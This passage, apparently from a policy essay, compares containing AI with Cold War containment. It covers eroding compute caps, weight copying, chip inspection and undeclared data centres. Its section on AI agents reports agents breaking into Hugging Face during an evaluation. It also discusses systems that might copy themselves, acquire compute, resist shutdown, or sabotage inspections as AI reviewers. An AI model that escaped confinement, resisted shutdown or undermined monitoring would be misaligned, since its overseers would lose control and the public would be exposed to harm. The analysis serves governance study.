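The United States sold little to the Soviet bloc, so it gave up little by restricting that trade. Governments that restrict AI would give up something they want for their hospitals, companies and armed forces. Suleyman includes these benefits in his definition of containment, which he hopes will make AI "one of the most extraordinarily beneficial inventions in human history".

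Barnett expects restraint to become more expensive as people come to rely on AI at work and at home, and as investors pay for data centres assuming that progress will continue. AI companies will lobby against limits, perhaps using their own systems to persuade the public. Soviet missiles helped sustain support for containment, whereas a policy of containing AI would have to survive elections in which many voters used AI every day.

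The pipeline crisis is a better guide to containing AI than the founding of NATO, because Western Europeans who feared the Soviet Union still wanted its gas. Atoms for Peace is also relevant, since it spread the benefits of nuclear technology together with the danger.

The usual reply is that governments can let people keep the models they already have, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would. Governments could also offer access to AI services as a reward for joining, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology.

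Both replies hold only if the existing models are safe to use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but Barnett notes that a handful can run it afterwards. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to police its use, on far more machines and just when the model is most useful.

### Copies

An army has to leave one place to occupy another, and once it withdraws, it is gone from the territory. Anyone who hands over a copy of an AI model's weights, however, keeps the original. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during normal training. A government could delete all its copies and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so, which is why Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

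People can also acquire a model's abilities in other ways. If the weights are open, they have the finished model and need only the hardware to run it. If only the method is published, they must find their own chips, data and skill. They can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's outputs, and may not need the stronger model's weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute.

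Secrecy offers only partial protection. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the wartime atomic bomb project. He concluded that even with security like Los Alamos's, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

The domino theory was mostly wrong about countries, but it fits model weights better. Thailand did not turn communist after Saigon fell, whereas a single leak can put a model's weights in every country the same day. NSC 68 claimed that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere, which describes the public release of a dangerous model fairly well. Kennan could accept the loss of minor places, but governments trying to contain AI would have to worry about the most careless laboratory as much as the most important one.

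A copied AI model works exactly as well as the original, so people trying to contain AI could not rely on a thief's incompetence, as the West partly could when Soviet factories tried to copy its technology.

Defenders of export controls point out that a copy goes out of date, as Soviet copies of Western chips did. Developers who steal a model still need a great deal of compute to train its successor. This is a strong argument for export controls if the goal is to keep a lead over a rival, but a much weaker one if the stolen model is already dangerous.

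### How a fixed limit wears away

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because they consider models that need that much compute dangerous. The ban limits compute, not what the model can do. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after five years an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers could then train the kind of model the ban was meant to prevent with less than half a per cent of the compute it allows.

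The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The latest published estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is slightly lower, at about 2.5-fold a year with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four measures, one of which is based on the falling price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them, so it is only an approximate guide to how fast a training cap would erode.

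Other estimates are much higher. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho now guesses tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, but says the answer might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how much less compute later developers need to match abilities others have already reached, and estimates about twentyfold a year.

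| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 4 × 10²³ |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 10²⁴ (10²⁵ to 4 × 10²¹) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10²¹ (3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 3 × 10¹⁹ (3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁴) |

Better data may not narrow the range soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year and describes the method as quite unreliable. On this evidence, diplomats could not write a sensible timetable of reductions into a treaty. But even at 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed falls about eightfold in five years.

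The cap therefore has to keep falling, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Unlike CoCom's lists, these controls would widen even without ambitious officials or frightened voters, and friendlier relations would not reverse this. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous training, and think it would be wrong to monitor them. Their limits on research are meant to keep home computers from reaching that point, but those limits extend the controls from machines to people and ideas.

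However, progress under a cap might be slower than in the past, because some past gains seem to have depended on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together with published results for other improvements, these experiments accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use and whose advantage grows with compute.

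On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from using one good idea at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growing compute. By one of Tadepalli's four measures, the gains that do not depend on scale are about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would still need about 6 × 10²⁵ in five years, and governments would barely need to lower the cap.

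Relying on this would be risky. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on small models and projected the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They also left out most improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the recent progress. Researchers under a cap could also keep looking for new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Capping researchers at eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. That count excludes failed experiments and later, larger tests, so a cap might have a greater effect.

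The two studies are compatible. Researchers could keep inventing under a cap but gain less from each invention, so erosion would probably continue at less than the historical rate.

Tadepalli gives governments another reason to care about efficiency. In a model of AI systems doing AI research, progress can accelerate by itself only if the systems both take over more of the work and become more productive per unit of compute. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli therefore suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could concentrate on efficiency, but a small team can do efficiency research unnoticed.

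### What inspectors could check

The best case for control is that advanced AI still depends on hardware that is hard to make and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, because so few companies make the processors, the memory or the machines needed to produce them. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Of some 20.2 million existing AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They have traced only 15 per cent to specific buildings, though they searched only for large sites.

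Inspectors could also quickly start checking declared data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes visits like those under the START nuclear treaties, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. According to Uppsala University (2026), most arms control inspectors have worked for one party to a treaty and inspected another party.

It is harder to find out what the chips are computing without exposing company secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a site. They could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) judges that governments could verify compliance with rules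 for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rules for weapons and other mobile devices would be much harder to verify, because armed forces would not want foreigners examining them.

None of this reveals an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would break down first at such sites, and cheaper training makes the problem worse. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the time each would need for a training run. It assumes that an H100 runs at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, but real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

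| Size of site | Power | Appearance | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of its size | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 32 years | 4 months |

A secret developer that needs 10²⁶ FLOP quickly must use a site that satellites can usually find. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the requirement will fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in five years, when a site with as much cooling equipment as a hotel could do the computation in about a month. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A government that tried hard to conceal its chips might hide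 10,000 or more.

Research is even harder to check. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists and automatic review of companies' code. It helps that few people can advance the frontier, and that promising ideas often need larger tests that inspectors might notice. But no known method could find every cluster of eight chips, and inspectors would depend heavily on people reporting their colleagues. Strong legal powers might also be used rarely, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never exercised their right to demand a short-notice inspection.

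Governments would then have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. No expert had calculated either number. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

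Daley expects the same difficulty to be worse with AI, because access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. Inspection also can't create a shared interest in restraint. Two governments that both fear a surprise might at least agree to declare large training runs in advance, even if they don't agree to limit them, but a country confident of gaining a permanent lead would have no reason to join.

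A physical bottleneck gave governments time to find secret nuclear programmes, and chips are a similar bottleneck for AI. But AI inspectors' task would get harder each time better methods reduced the number of chips needed, whereas the IAEA does not have to keep lowering its estimate of how much uranium a bomb requires.

### AI agents as adversaries

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision and, unlike uranium, sometimes get around the limits people set. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August. This has made it more natural to speak of AI as an opponent, and perhaps to think that Kennan's doctrine fits it better after all.

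The comparison is useful to engineers, who should assume that a capable agent may find any gap in its confinement, much as Western officials had to assume that the KGB would find gaps in export controls. Barnett considers future systems that could copy themselves to new servers, obtain computing power and resist attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail. People would then have to respond to pressure at constantly shifting points, and Lippmann's complaint that containment gives the opponent the initiative would fully apply.

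The comparison is weaker for strategy. Soviet leaders had a country to lose and could make promises on its behalf. An agent may run as thousands of copies, and nobody knows whether deleting some would deter the others, or whether a later version would keep a bargain an earlier one made. Agents also have nothing like the internal decay that Kennan expected would make the Soviet Union easier to live with.

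Developers have powers over their AI agents that Kennan never had over the Kremlin. They can read an agent's records, test it many times, retrain it and switch it off, provided it has not escaped their control. As long as an identifiable company runs the computers, pressuring that company is likely to achieve more than trying to deter the software. Agents make containment more urgent and technically harder, but so far they have not turned it into a contest between two governments.

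AI systems that do research would also change verification. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors could no longer rely on the scarcity of human experts to limit secret research, because anyone with suitable hardware could copy an AI researcher and run it out of sight. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people, since this raises fewer legal and moral objections. They might use other AI systems to do the monitoring. Cold War inspectors could usually trust their own instruments, but these governments would need to be confident that nobody could trick the AI reviewers and that the reviewers were not sabotaging the inspection.

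### Information technology as a precedent

Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that advanced AI has more in common with earlier information technologies than with nuclear weapons. This is also a reason not to use the Soviet Union as the model. Dumbacher groups AI with "non-kinetic" technologies, which have military effects only through the information they carry or the equipment they control. Arms control has usually relied on tests, quantities or uses that other countries can see, and a general-purpose program has few of these.

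Governments have had little success controlling such technologies. They have coordinated the use of telecommunications since 1865 through what is now the International Telecommunication Union. United Nations expert groups have produced voluntary rules and confidence-building measures on cyberattacks. No international agreement restricts automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. By contrast, treaties cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though some of these treaties have little means of enforcement.

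This comparison fits AI in everyday use better than Kennan's doctrine or the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The same model can draft a letter or help with a cyberattack, and people use it in too many places for inspectors to watch. CoCom faced a smaller version of this problem in its dispute over personal computers.

It fits the training of the most powerful models less well, because for now that still requires scarce chips and buildings with conspicuous cooling systems. The distinction between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies also doesn't reliably predict what governments will accept. Dumbacher classes autonomous weapons as kinetic, but lists only a political declaration on them. Countries have kept cooperating over radio partly because whoever causes interference can disrupt their own signals as well as everyone else's, whereas a country that breaks an AI agreement may expect to gain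 from it.

If AI follows the precedent of information technology, governments will find it easier to agree on technical standards, warnings and incident reports than on limits. The reporting channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits that forecast. Governments have tried similar measures against cyberattacks for years, but Dumbacher notes that the United States is still vulnerable to such attacks.
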